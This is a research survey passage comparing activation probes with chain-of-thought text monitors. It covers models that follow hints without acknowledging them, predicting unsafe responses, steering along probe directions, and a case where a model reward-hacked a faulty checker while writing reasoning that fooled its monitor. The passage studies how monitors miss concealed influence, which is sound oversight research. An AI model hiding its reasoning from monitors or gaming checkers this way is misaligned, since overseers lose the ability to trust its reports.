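A separate set of probes predicted which option the hint had pointed to. At the last token of the reasoning, their accuracy was high for Qwen and Gemma and lower, but still well above chance, for Llama. The probes could identify the hinted option even when the model gave a different answer, so they were not just detecting the answer the model was about to give.

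Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked how well the probe recovered the hinted option over the course of the reasoning, but only for Qwen on MMLU with a sycophancy hint. At layer 20, accuracy was 0.99 at the start, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They read this U shape as a sign that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer, although the text never mentions the hint.

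The high value at the beginning shows little more than that the model has processed the hint, which appeared at the end of the question a few tokens earlier. A model about to ignore the hint could produce the same value. The fall in the middle is also weaker evidence than it looks, because single-token probes also did badly inside long responses in Boppana and colleagues' study, and the model can still retrieve the hint from the prompt.

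The rise at the end is more informative because the final answer alone doesn't explain why the hinted letter becomes readable again just before the model answers. But a model that has decided on C might well compare C with the hinted letter, D, before answering, which would make D readable too.

### Which responses the comparison left out

Mirtaheri and Belkin removed responses to sycophancy and metadata hints from both training and testing if the reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They checked a sample with GPT-5-nano and found that these keywords identified nearly all the responses that mentioned the hint. They didn't filter responses to consistency hints, because a consistency hint is a prefilled answer with no name for the model to mention.

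The filter follows from the paper's definition of motivated reasoning, which requires that the model not acknowledge the hint. It also removes the cases that would be easiest for a monitor. If the model writes "the expert indicates D, so I'll go with D" in its reasoning, any competent reader can tell that it followed the hint.

The choice between the two detectors depends partly on how common such cases are. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give a rough estimate in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. They added misleading hints to MMLU questions and used a probe to decide which responses the hints had influenced. Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged relying on the hint in 28.6% of the influenced responses, and Gemma 2 9B in 23.1%.

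Suppose a monitor has an AUC of 0.65 on responses that don't mention the hint. If a quarter of motivated responses mention it, and the monitor scores each of those above every aligned response, its AUC rises to 0.74 on the unfiltered set (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.65). The gain would be smaller in practice, because models sometimes also mention a hint that agrees with their own answer ("the expert is right"). A probe might also do better on the unfiltered set.

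The filtered comparison is the right way to test whether activations reveal an influence that the text omits, but it is weaker evidence of how a monitor would perform on everything a model writes.

### A trained probe against an untrained monitor

Each probe learned from labelled examples of the same model, dataset and hint it was tested on. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, received a general description of the task and no examples. A probe could therefore learn which kinds of AQuA question make Llama follow an expert's hint, while the monitor had to predict Llama's behaviour without that information. The next section discusses a text classifier trained on the same labels, which could learn the same patterns.

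Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, show how well a probe can do from the question alone. They took mathematics problems that a model had answered wrongly, asked them again with a hint towards the correct answer, and kept the responses in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with responses to problems the model had solved without help. A probe applied at the end of the response separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.752 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.835 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes given only the question reached 0.646 and 0.664.

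The two groups consist of different problems, so one is probably harder than the other, and a question-only probe can use that difference to tell them apart. Mirtaheri and Belkin's groups also contain different questions, since the same question with the same hint can't be both motivated and aligned unless the model's answers vary between runs. A model is presumably more likely to follow a hint when it's unsure, and its uncertainty can often be predicted from the question.

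Question difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain the probes' performance. Angdembay and colleagues applied Llama's hint probes to a separate set of wrong answers for which human annotators had marked the reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. The average AUC across layers was 0.616, better than chance, while a question-only probe trained on the same hint labels did no better than chance. For Qwen, the probes trained on mathematics didn't transfer. So these probes can detect something that a response shares with other unfaithful reasoning, but it is unclear what.

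The monitor's size could matter even more than its lack of training, because a monitor that can solve the questions has an advantage. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, hints point to each option equally often, and the model is equally likely to follow any hint it disagrees with. Then 80% of its aligned responses are correct, because they match its own answers. Only about 7% of its motivated responses are correct, because a hint that contradicts a mostly accurate model is usually wrong. A monitor that ignored the reasoning and checked only whether the final answer was correct would have an AUC of about 0.87. If a small monitor does poorly, the text may be uninformative, or the monitor may be too weak to identify wrong answers.

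### Why the labels do not require early commitment

Even if the comparison were fair in every other way, the labels limit what a good score can show about commitment. Motivated and aligned responses all match the hint, and they differ only in whether the model gives the same answer without it. A detector that identifies this difference can therefore separate the two groups perfectly without any information about when the model settled on its answer.

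The table shows four cases of the planet question with a hint for D. In all of them the model ends up answering D.

| Own answer without the hint | When the model settles on D | Label | Does the hint conflict with the model's own answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Before the reasoning | Aligned | No |
| D | During the reasoning | Aligned | No |
| C | Before the reasoning | Motivated | Yes |
| C | During the reasoning | Motivated | Yes |

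If the four cases are equally common, a perfect detector of conflict has an AUC of 1.0, while a perfect detector of early commitment has an AUC of 0.5, because the model settled on its answer early in half of each group. In the last row, the hint biases the reasoning as the model writes it, so the response is motivated even though its answer wasn't settled in advance.

*Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that a model's activations contain a signal of conflict between its memory and the text in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues recorded Llama 3 8B's answers to questions without any supporting text, then gave it a passage that either supported or contradicted each answer. A logistic regression on the activation at the last prompt token distinguished the two kinds of passage with about 90% accuracy,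 and was most accurate at layer 14 of 32. Probes that predicted whether the model would follow the passage or its memory kept improving until layer 16, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source. A fuller follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), also found the conflict signal in the middle layers.

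A contradicting passage is much longer than a one-line hint, and the classifier may have partly detected altered text, so we can't assume the 90% applies to the hint experiments. Still, the result makes the shortcut plausible. There is also mild evidence against it: Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes improved all the way to the last layers, whereas the conflict signal in Llama 3 8B weakened slightly after layer 14.

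A non-linear probe can compare the hint with the model's own answer even if the model has not. Suppose there are two options, and the activations contain one number for the hinted option and one for the model's own answer, each +1 or −1. The two conflict when the product of the numbers is −1. No weighted sum of the numbers separates conflict from agreement, so a linear probe fails, but an RFM can learn the rule. The hinted option can be read from the activations before the reasoning, with 0.99 accuracy in the Qwen example, and the model's own answer probably can be too for many questions. The RFM's advantage over the linear probe was greatest before the reasoning, as expected if the RFM makes the comparison itself, although other non-linear patterns would have the same effect.

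Adding resistant responses to the comparison group makes the shortcut less effective but doesn't remove it. Resistant responses also involve a conflict, so a perfect conflict detector would separate motivated responses from aligned ones but do no better than chance at separating them from resistant ones. Its AUC would be the share of aligned responses in the comparison group plus half the share of resistant ones. With 40% aligned and 60% resistant, that gives 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. If aligned responses made up between 30% and 64% of the group, the detector would score within the reported range of 0.65 to 0.82 without any information about whether the model will follow the hint. The probes may well detect more than conflict, but these scores don't establish that.

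Comparing only motivated and resistant responses would be more telling, because the hint contradicts the model's own answer in both. Hong and colleagues come close to this comparison. Their hints always name a wrong option, and their models answered 70 to 81% of the MMLU questions correctly without a hint, so most of the examples involve a conflict. They trained linear probes at the last token of the hint, before any reasoning, to detect whether the hint influenced the model. Across this and two unrelated tasks, the probes were 83 to 91% accurate on new examples. However, the probes classified only 13.8% of Qwen3-8B's responses as influenced by the hint. If that share is accurate, always predicting "not influenced" would be right 86% of the time. The F1 score for the influenced class is more informative, because it combines the share of influenced cases that a probe finds with the share of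 its "influenced" predictions that are correct. It ranged from 0.75 to 0.95 across the three tasks.

These probes avoid most of the conflict shortcut, but they could still work by detecting uncertainty. If a model follows hints mainly when its confidence is low, a probe for low confidence will predict hint-following well, whether the model adopts the hinted answer immediately or only after several paragraphs.

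### Labels from a single pair of runs

A label based on one run of each prompt can also be wrong by chance. For example, a model might choose C or D with equal probability, regardless of hints. When the hint points to D, half of its responses will end in D, and half of those will be paired with an unhinted response that ends in C. The researcher will label them motivated although the hint had no effect.

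Angdembay and colleagues checked how stable such labels were by asking their models the original questions again, without the hint. The models had answered all of them wrongly the first time, but solved 59% on a second attempt. One model failed twice more in a row on only 25% of the problems, and the other on 29%. In most cases, then, the model could reach the hinted answer without the hint. The label shows that two particular responses differed, but not that the model needed the hint to reach the answer.

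Unstable labels would lower the best AUC either detector could achieve, so a moderate score could result from unstable labels or from a weak signal.

Hong and colleagues use a label that depends less on chance. They compare the probability that the model assigns to the hinted option with and without the hint, and count the model as influenced if the difference exceeds a threshold. This label also counts cases where a hint raises the probability of D from 10% to 40% without changing the answer. It still depends on which answer the model favors without the hint, because a hint for an option that already has a probability of 95% can add at most five percentage points.

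Researchers could also record when the answer settled. For each hinted prompt, they could force an answer before any reasoning and let the model continue several times from the same point. If the forced answer and nearly all the continuations matched the hint, while repeated runs without the hint mostly gave another answer, that would be good evidence that the hint had changed the answer and that the model had committed to it early. A probe trained on those labels would have to distinguish early from late commitment among responses that all followed the hint, so detecting conflict alone would no longer be enough.

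## Fair baselines, stronger monitors and other detection tasks

In the hint study, the trained probes' lead over GPT-5-nano could come from the activations, from the training or from the weakness of the monitor. To find out which, researchers have to keep everything else about the two detectors the same. Six questions help to judge any claim that probes beat monitors:

1. Did a text classifier learn from the same labels as the probe? If not, the probe may lead only because it had training.
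2. Did both detectors have access to the same text? An activation at the end of the answer depends on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, so a monitor that gets only the reasoning starts at a disadvantage.
3. How strong was the monitor, and how much effort went into it? Researchers often try dozens of layers and settings for a probe but only one prompt for a monitor.
4. Which examples were in the test? Both detectors should face new questions, preferably from a different dataset too, and the researchers shouldn't have removed the cases that one detector finds easy.
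5. Does the result hold under more than one metric? Some metrics depend on each detector's threshold, others only on how it ranks the examples.
6. How well does a simple rule do, such as flagging every wrong answer?

### Predicting an unsafe response

Open reasoning models often lose some of their safety training when developers fine-tune them on mathematics and science. When asked how to smuggle drugs across a border, such a model may write in its reasoning that this is illegal and then give instructions anyway. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested how well different detectors predict from the reasoning whether the final response will be safe, meaning a refusal. They used five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and three sets of harmful requests.

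Their probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activation at the end of a sentence, which they first compressed to 50 numbers. They compared it with several readers of the text:

- GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini worked from instructions, in some runs with the probe's training examples added to the prompt.
- ModernBERT, a small text classifier, learned from the same labels as the probe.
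- Three existing classifiers, one from each set of requests, judged whether the reasoning itself was harmful.
- Seven graduate students in computer science read the reasoning and made their own predictions.

The test with the students used only 100 training and 60 test examples. The probe had a higher F1 score for safe responses than the students or the GPT models. Students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, and in interviews they described relying on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. If about a quarter of the 60 responses were safe, as in much of the full data, these F1 scores depend on only about 15 safe responses.

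The larger tests are more informative. For the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, the probe's F1 on the three sets of requests was 69, 71 and 74 out of 100. GPT-4.1-nano scored 52, 51 and 55, and ModernBERT scored 44, 32 and 65. The next table covers all five models on one set, StrongReject, and gives the highest score by any text monitor. PR-AUC summarises, across all thresholds, the trade-off between finding the safe responses and being right when labelling a response safe.

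| Model | Chance level | F1, best text monitor | F1, probe | PR-AUC, best text monitor | PR-AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 27.0 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B | 14.0 | 46.8 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 44.8 | 66.6 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.7 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.9 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |

The probe has a higher F1 for every model, but its PR-AUC is clearly higher for two models, about equal for two and lower for one. F1 measures a detector at a single threshold. The harmfulness classifiers detect whether a text is harmful, which is a different task from the probe's, and Chan and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for those that give continuous scores. A better threshold could raise these classifiers' F1 without changing what they extract from the reasoning. Part of the probe's lead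 in F1 therefore probably comes from being fitted to the task.

ModernBERT was also trained on the task and still did badly, which is some evidence that the probe's advantage comes from reading activations as well as from training. But ModernBERT is much smaller than the models whose reasoning it read, and it often did worse than GPT-4.1-nano, which had no training on the task. A large language model fine-tuned on the probe's labels would have been a stronger baseline.

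Chan and colleagues also tested how early the probe could predict the final response. They cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model respond from there, which is a form of forced answering. They trained a probe to predict this immediate response, then applied it to partial reasoning to predict the final one. Its F1 rose roughly linearly, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. This doesn't look like the sudden commitment that Scalena and colleagues found on mathematics problems, although averaging over many responses would hide jumps that come at different points.

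The F1 of 50 at the start shows that the request already makes some outcomes likely. The comparison didn't include a classifier on the request text, the control that Mendi and Bent used, so the score may partly reflect which kinds of request the model tends to refuse. Only the probe was tested on predicting ahead, so a text monitor might have predicted the outcome just as early.

### Using the whole sequence of probe readings

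A single reading may also miss useful information. Suppose a probe gives a 60% probability of an unsafe response at the end of two pieces of reasoning. In the first, the probability rose steadily from 10%. In the second, it swung between 20% and 90%, so the model may be much less settled on its response there.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) ran a probe at every token, treated the readings as a curve, and described each curve by its volatility, its trend and the level it settled at. Across four reasoning models and four datasets on safety and mathematics, these features separated the eventual outcomes better than a single reading did.

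The way the probe combined tokens mattered even more. Taking the maximum over tokens gave an AUC of up to 0.95, while averaging the tokens or using only the last one gave results close to chance. Last-token probes don't always fail, since Chan and colleagues did well with single tokens at the ends of sentences. But because this one choice can move a probe from near chance to 0.95, a researcher who tries several probe designs and reports the best should also try several prompts for the monitor.

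### Giving the text monitor the same training

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, come closest to a fair comparison. They trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B to follow a user's suggestion, such as a remark that the answer is probably 1020. The suggestion was always correct. As in the hint study, they counted a response as relying on the suggestion if the model switched to the suggested answer.

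Correct hints make the task harder for a monitor that only checks whether the answer matches the hint. When the hint is wrong, this check is enough to detect reliance, because the model would rarely have chosen that answer by itself. With correct hints, the check also flags every problem that the model could solve without help.

The detectors included a language model fine-tuned on the same labels as the probe. The table shows average AUCs for the version of Llama that writes out its reasoning, on datasets that the researchers hadn't used to train the detectors.

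| Detector | School mathematics (SVAMP) | Social situations (SIQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: flag every answer that matches the hint | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B, working from instructions | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Attention probe on the answer tokens | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The probe's advantage nearly disappears on mathematics. The text monitors do well there because the model's answer often contradicts its own calculation. For example, the model may calculate 60 and then answer 72 because the user suggested 72. On the mathematics problems used for training and the main test, the answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of hint-reliant responses and 4% of the others.

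Responses to questions about everyday situations contain fewer such traces, because a plausible argument can support more than one option. In the everyday-reasoning dataset, the reasoning didn't mention the chosen option in 26% of hint-reliant responses and 7% of the others. Ferreira and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the reasoning in hint-reliant responses with reasoning from another question, chosen at random, to force a mismatch. The fine-tuned monitor's average AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

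They also trained a probe on the reasoning tokens alone and compared it with a text monitor that read only the reasoning. On mathematics, the text monitor usually did better. The probe's strongest evidence was therefore in the answer tokens, which appear too late for early detection. On everyday questions, the probe kept some advantage, but both scores were lower.

Probes also don't always transfer well. Ferreira and colleagues tested versions of the model that reason in a few internal vectors instead of words, so an ordinary monitor has nothing to read. When the probe for one such version was moved from the original everyday questions to SIQA, its average AUC fell by 0.25, to 0.53, which is barely above chance. All these results come from one small model trained to follow hints, and larger models that follow hints without such training may leave different traces.

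### Unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers

A detector can also score well by relying on something that merely accompanies the behaviour. Angdembay and colleagues show this on FaithCoT-Bench, which contains about 1,300 responses from four models, with human labels for whether the reasoning was faithful. The annotators marked the reasoning as unfaithful in about 45% of the responses with a wrong answer and 14% of those with a right one. A rule that flags every wrong answer therefore has an AUC of about 0.70, although it requires the answer key and ignores the reasoning.

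None of the behavioural metrics did better than this rule. These metrics score a response by, for example, how much the answer changes when a step is missing, or how well each step follows from the earlier ones. However, a GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.78 without the answer key.

Angdembay and colleagues then tested right and wrong answers separately, so that correctness could no longer help identify unfaithful reasoning. Among right answers, three of the metrics had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67 and the judge had an AUC of 0.83. Among wrong answers, which contained most of the unfaithful reasoning, no metric was detectably better than chance and the judge's AUC fell to 0.68.

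One metric measures how much the answer's probability changes when each step of the reasoning is removed in turn, on the assumption that faithful reasoning affects the answer more. Among right answers the opposite was true, with an average change of 0.23 for faithful reasoning and 0.41 for unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that solved the problem can work out a missing step again, while a model that only rationalised its answer depends more on the text. An answer that does not change when reasoning is removed may therefore be one that the model can recompute, which is another reason not to treat removal tests as direct evidence of commitment.

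Linear probes found a signal among Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers, where the metrics had failed, and among Qwen 2.5 7B's right answers. No single direction worked for both right and wrong answers, so a probe that detects unfaithful reasoning when the model is right may be useless when it is wrong.

The source of the training examples also affected whether probes transferred. One easy way to produce rationalisations is to instruct a model to choose its answer first and then justify it. Angdembay and colleagues did this with seven models, and probes trained on the results didn't transfer to the human labels in either group. Probes trained on unacknowledged hints transferred in some cases, as described earlier. A model that is instructed to rationalise is apparently in a different internal state from one that does so unprompted, and a probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than the rationalisation.

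### What activations can add in principle

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) study how accurate an ideal monitor could be, rather than comparing particular detectors as the experiments above do. They write X for the prompt, Z for the written reasoning, O for the model's output and Y for the property the monitor has to detect, such as cheating on a test. The ideal monitor has the exact probability of each value of Y given its input, and picks the most likely value.

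Their first result limits how much the reasoning can add to the prompt:

accuracy with X and Z − accuracy with X alone ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

The term I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much Z reduces the remaining uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. They prove a similar bound for the advantage of seeing the output, and the same argument works for activations, written here as A:

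0 ≤ accuracy with X, Z and A − accuracy with X and Z ≤ √(2 I(Y; A | X, Z))

The proof starts with an ideal monitor, whose accuracy is the probability of the most likely label. Extra evidence can therefore improve accuracy only as much as it changes the label probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits the size of that change to the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Averaged over all cases, this divergence is the mutual information. Taking the average inside the square root can only make the bound larger, so it still holds.

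The bound implies that activations can help an ideal reader only if they contain information about the property that the prompt and reasoning don't. But the bound is loose. With 0.02 nats of such information, about 3% of what it takes to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds, it allows a gap of up to √0.04, or 20 percentage points. The gap on a yes-or-no property can't exceed 50 points anyway, so the bound adds no constraint once the information reaches 0.125 nats.

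For an ordinary language model, the information term is zero, because anyone with the weights and the tokens can recompute the activations by running the model over the transcript. The ideal monitor of Anwar and colleagues already has what the weights would provide, the exact probability of each output given the prompt and reasoning, so activations can't improve its predictions. The argument fails if the monitor receives only a summary of the reasoning, or if the model reasons partly in vectors that never become text.

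The theory may also not cover early commitment. Anwar and colleagues assume that Y depends on the output and perhaps the prompt, and they say it's unclear whether their analysis applies to properties of the computation itself. Early commitment is one of those, since two models can produce the same output after settling on it at different times. The zero doesn't depend on this assumption, because the text and weights fix the activations.

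When a probe beats a text monitor, the cause is a limit on what the monitor can feasibly compute. Anwar and colleagues divide a real monitor's shortfall into two errors. The information gap is the monitor's failure to predict what the model will do after its written reasoning. Elicitation error is the monitor's failure to judge that behaviour correctly, even if it knew what the behaviour would be. In the experiments on unsafe responses, a monitor that can't tell whether ambiguous reasoning will end in a refusal has an information gap. One that expects smuggling instructions but considers them harmless makes an elicitation error.

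A copy of the tested model, fine-tuned on the probe's labels and given the same text, would be an especially fair baseline monitor to compare with the probe. At least in theory, the copy could compute anything about the text that the original computes, so there would be no information gap between the monitor and the probe.

The remaining difference is in usable information, which is how much an input improves the predictions of a limited class of detectors, such as linear classifiers or small language models. Computation can make information usable even though it can't create information in the ordinary sense. An activation vector contains the results of billions of operations that a reader of the text would otherwise have to reproduce.

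### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The best argument for monitors is that models cannot produce some behaviour without writing informative text. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that when a task takes more than one forward pass, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read. They tested this by giving Gemini models hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints stated that answer, and others gave a calculation that led to it.

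Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model they chose 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer. They counted how often the model followed a hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint.

With simple hints, this excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required calculation, it was near zero for most models. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B still had an excess of 5 points, and Qwen3.5-122B had one of 17 points, though on a different type of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these more complex hints often, but almost always disclosed that it had done so.

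These results support Emmons and colleagues, but the experiment doesn't show why a model ignores a complex hint. The model may be unable to decode the hint, or working through it may make the model less willing to follow it.

Models also differ in which calculations they have to write down. For hints based on multiplying large numbers, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's decoding accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. As models learn to do more in a single pass, fewer behaviours require written reasoning, so a safety argument that relies on this requirement has to be checked again for each model.

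Even where models could have decoded a hint silently, they mostly did so in the text, and unmentioned hint-following never exceeded 30% for any pair of model and puzzle type. This helps monitors, but models could stop writing out the decoding more easily than if they needed to do it in the text. Among the public training stages of the OLMo 3 model, the version trained on example responses was the most open about following hints. Later training on preferences made the model follow hints less often, but conceal it more often when it did.

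The necessity argument also requires that the bad behaviour needs written reasoning, which may not be true even when the task needs it. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B by reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems, with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number as correct. The prompt encouraged the model to try negative answers. Giving a negative number takes no reasoning, but reasoning did help with solving the problems. Before this training, the model solved 34% of 100 test problems within four attempts with reasoning and 16% without.

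By the end of training, the model exploited the checker in 99% of its responses, often after writing what looked like an honest solution. A monitor that read the problem and the reasoning judged only 32% of the responses correctly, although the training had not rewarded the model for deceiving it. When training did reward reasoning that the monitor approved of, the monitor's accuracy fell to 6%. A further reward for reasoning that made the output more predictable raised accuracy to 94% and cut exploitation to about 1%. The same reward was less effective for translating mathematics into formal code, where the monitor's accuracy reached only 51%.

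It is harder to establish how often a model follows a hint without leaving any trace in its text. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched 10,506 responses from twelve open reasoning models for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked". In every response, the model had chosen the wrong option that a hint pointed to.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
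| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A monitor that reads only the visible answer would find no mention of the hint in two-thirds of these cases, so the answer to the second question on the checklist can determine the outcome of a comparison. The share with no mention anywhere ranged from 2.4% when a professor endorsed the option to about 38% when the hint was a visual pattern.

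The 11.8% could be too high as an estimate of silent influence. Young didn't check what the models would have answered without the hint, so some of these responses may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match it. Models may also have acknowledged a hint in words that weren't on the list. The estimate could also be too low, because the list included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with the hint.

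The figure is much lower than the results of Hong and colleagues imply. Their two models failed to acknowledge the hint in 71 to 77% of influenced responses. Young tested models trained to reason at length, which have more opportunities to mention a hint. He also counted any mention of a keyword, while Hong and colleagues looked for an admission of relying on the hint. A model can discuss the professor's opinion, claim to have set it aside and then give the professor's answer. Young's method would count that response as acknowledging the hint, but a monitor would still have to work out that the claim was false.

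## Testing whether the probed signal drives the answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so to find out whether a signal affects the answer, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. In the arithmetic experiments of Kudo and colleagues, probes recovered a variable that was irrelevant to the answer. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tests separately whether a model's activations contain a practical constraint on a decision and whether that constraint affects what the model decides.

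### Steering along the probe's direction

The usual way to do this is steering. Cox and colleagues steered their five instruction-tuned models as follows:

1. Take the probe's direction w, the average "yes" activation minus the average "no" activation, from the layer where the probe had the highest AUC.
2. Select test questions that the model answered correctly, and separate those it answered "yes" from those it answered "no".
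3. Let the model answer again, adding a multiple of w to the residual stream at that layer for every token after the prompt: new x = x + αw. A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Always push against the original answer, raising the strength in steps of 2 up to 20.
4. Count how many answers change at each strength.
5. Repeat the procedure with random directions that have the same length as w and are at right angles to it.

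The two-number example from the section on training probes shows what the last step controls for. In that example, w was (5, 0), and the new activation (2, 2) had a dot product with w of 10. Steering with α = −1 moves the activation to (−3, 2) and the dot product to −15, well onto the "no" side. The vector (0, 5) has the same length as w but is at right angles to it. Adding it moves the activation just as far, to (2, 7), but the dot product stays at 10. If both vectors change the answer equally often, the model is merely reacting to being pushed, whatever the direction.

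To construct such a vector, one draws a random vector r, subtracts its component along w, ((r · w) / (w · w)) w, and rescales the result to the length of w. The subtraction changes little when activations have thousands of entries. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 3,584 entries per activation, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with w before the subtraction.

Since w is the difference between the two averages, α = 1 would move an average "no" activation exactly onto the average "yes". At α = 10, the push is ten times that difference, and it is repeated at every token.

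### Why random steering tends towards 50%

Large pushes in any direction eventually break a model's reasoning. Suppose that at some strength a share c of the responses have lost track of the question and end in a guess. On a yes-or-no question half of those guesses match the original answer by luck, so the share of changed answers is c/2. If 60% of the responses are guesses, 30% of the answers change. When all of them are guesses, 50% change. (With four options the figure would be 75%.)

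A flip rate of 40% could come from a vector unrelated to the answer. A rate well above 50% can't come from the model guessing evenly between two answers, but for lower rates the probe's direction has to be compared with random directions at the same strength.

A broken model may also give the same response to every question. If it always picks option A, half of the answers still change, because Cox and colleagues randomised which option came first. If it always says "no", every original "yes" changes. Steering in both directions reveals the second problem, because a vector that only made the model say "no" would fail on the questions where the aim is "yes".

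### Results on the instruction-tuned models

Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering along random directions for every model and task. According to the paper's summary, it flipped over 50% of answers. Random steering also changed many answers, with the share generally levelling off at around 50%, as expected from the argument above. At high strengths, many responses no longer contained a readable answer, so most tests stopped before α reached 20.

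The gap was widest in the two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random pushes did less damage there, not because the probe's direction was unusually effective. Cox and colleagues suggest that larger models represent features more sparsely, so an arbitrary direction is less likely to interfere with anything important. In the smaller models, general damage may account for a larger share of the flips along w.

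The questions used to test random directions included some that the model had originally answered wrongly. Those answers are probably less stable, which would raise the flip rate for random directions and make the comparison slightly harder for the probe. But the comparison is also easy in one respect, because a random direction probably corresponds to nothing the model computes with. The probe's direction, w, connects the averages of real activations, and later layers may respond strongly to any direction of that kind. A harder control would be a direction that separates "yes" from "no" on an unrelated task.

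One can also check that an intervention has no effect where it shouldn't. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* does this with activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another, in this case a run whose prompt states the constraint explicitly. The patch counts as a success only if it shifts the model's preference by more than 1 nat (a factor of about 2.7 in the odds) when the constraint applies, and by no more than 1 nat when the constraint is removed from the scenario.

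### The reasoning that follows a changed answer

If steering changes the answer, the written reasoning before it has to either change too or stop supporting the conclusion. Cox and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the steered responses that ended in a wrong answer, along with the correct answer, and asked it whether any premise was false and whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
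|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In a question about a golf tournament, Mya finished below Ada and Mel finished above Ada, so Ada did not come first. When steered towards "yes", Qwen 2.5 1.5B confabulated a premise, writing that "Ada finished above Mel", which reverses the order given in the question. It then validly concluded from this false premise that Ada had won.

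In one case of non-entailment, where the answer doesn't follow from the stated reasoning, Gemma 2 2B was asked whether "Limes is the cheapest" is plausible for a fruit stand where limes are the cheapest fruit. Steered towards "no", the model wrote that limes are the cheapest and that papayas cost more, then answered that the statement was implausible.

The third outcome, which Cox and colleagues call hallucination, was the most common in a random sample of 200 classified responses. GPT-5-mini put 108 of them in this category, 47 in confabulation and 40 in non-entailment. It labelled the remaining five sound, which must be a mistake, since every answer in the sample was wrong. Some hallucinated responses are close to gibberish, such as one that describes a wish to be disabled as neutral "as a phraseology" and contains the non-word "choyevness". Others are fluent but muddle the content of the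 premises. The share of hallucinated responses grew with steering strength and was highest on Logical Deduction, so at the strongest settings many flips come from responses whose reasoning had broken down.

These counts depend on a single judge, GPT-5-mini. When it classified the same 200 responses a second time, it gave the same label to 81.5% of them. If the second set of labels had been assigned at random in the same proportions, about 41% would have matched. In 34 of the 37 disagreements, one of the two labels was hallucination, and no response moved between confabulation and non-entailment. The judge therefore separates those two consistently, but it separates either of them from hallucination less consistently. It could also repeat the same mistake, so agreement between the two runs doesn't show that the labels are accurate.

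### Where the push takes effect

Cox and colleagues use the two patterns to answer two objections. The first is that steering only makes the model worse at reasoning. Confabulated reasoning counts against this, because the model needs some competence to invent the particular falsehood that supports the new answer. The second is that steering changes the reasoning, which then determines the answer, so w would represent something about the argument rather than the answer. Non-entailment counts against this, because the answer changes while the argument still supports the old one.

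Both replies have gaps. Steering could corrupt the model's beliefs, and its written reasoning might then accurately reflect a corrupted belief. The tokens associated with w for Anachronisms suggest that it carries a general concept such as "impossible". If so, steering along w could make the model deny ordinary facts. Steering in the opposite direction is harder to explain by a changed belief, because the model then has to invent a fact that fits the case, as with Mel and Ada.

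The gap in the second reply is more serious, and Cox and colleagues concede it. They added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those in which the model writes its answer, so the steering may have acted directly on the final choice between "yes" and "no". The response about limes is what one would expect in that case, because the premises stay intact and only the verdict flips. Such responses don't require the model to have formed an answer before reasoning.

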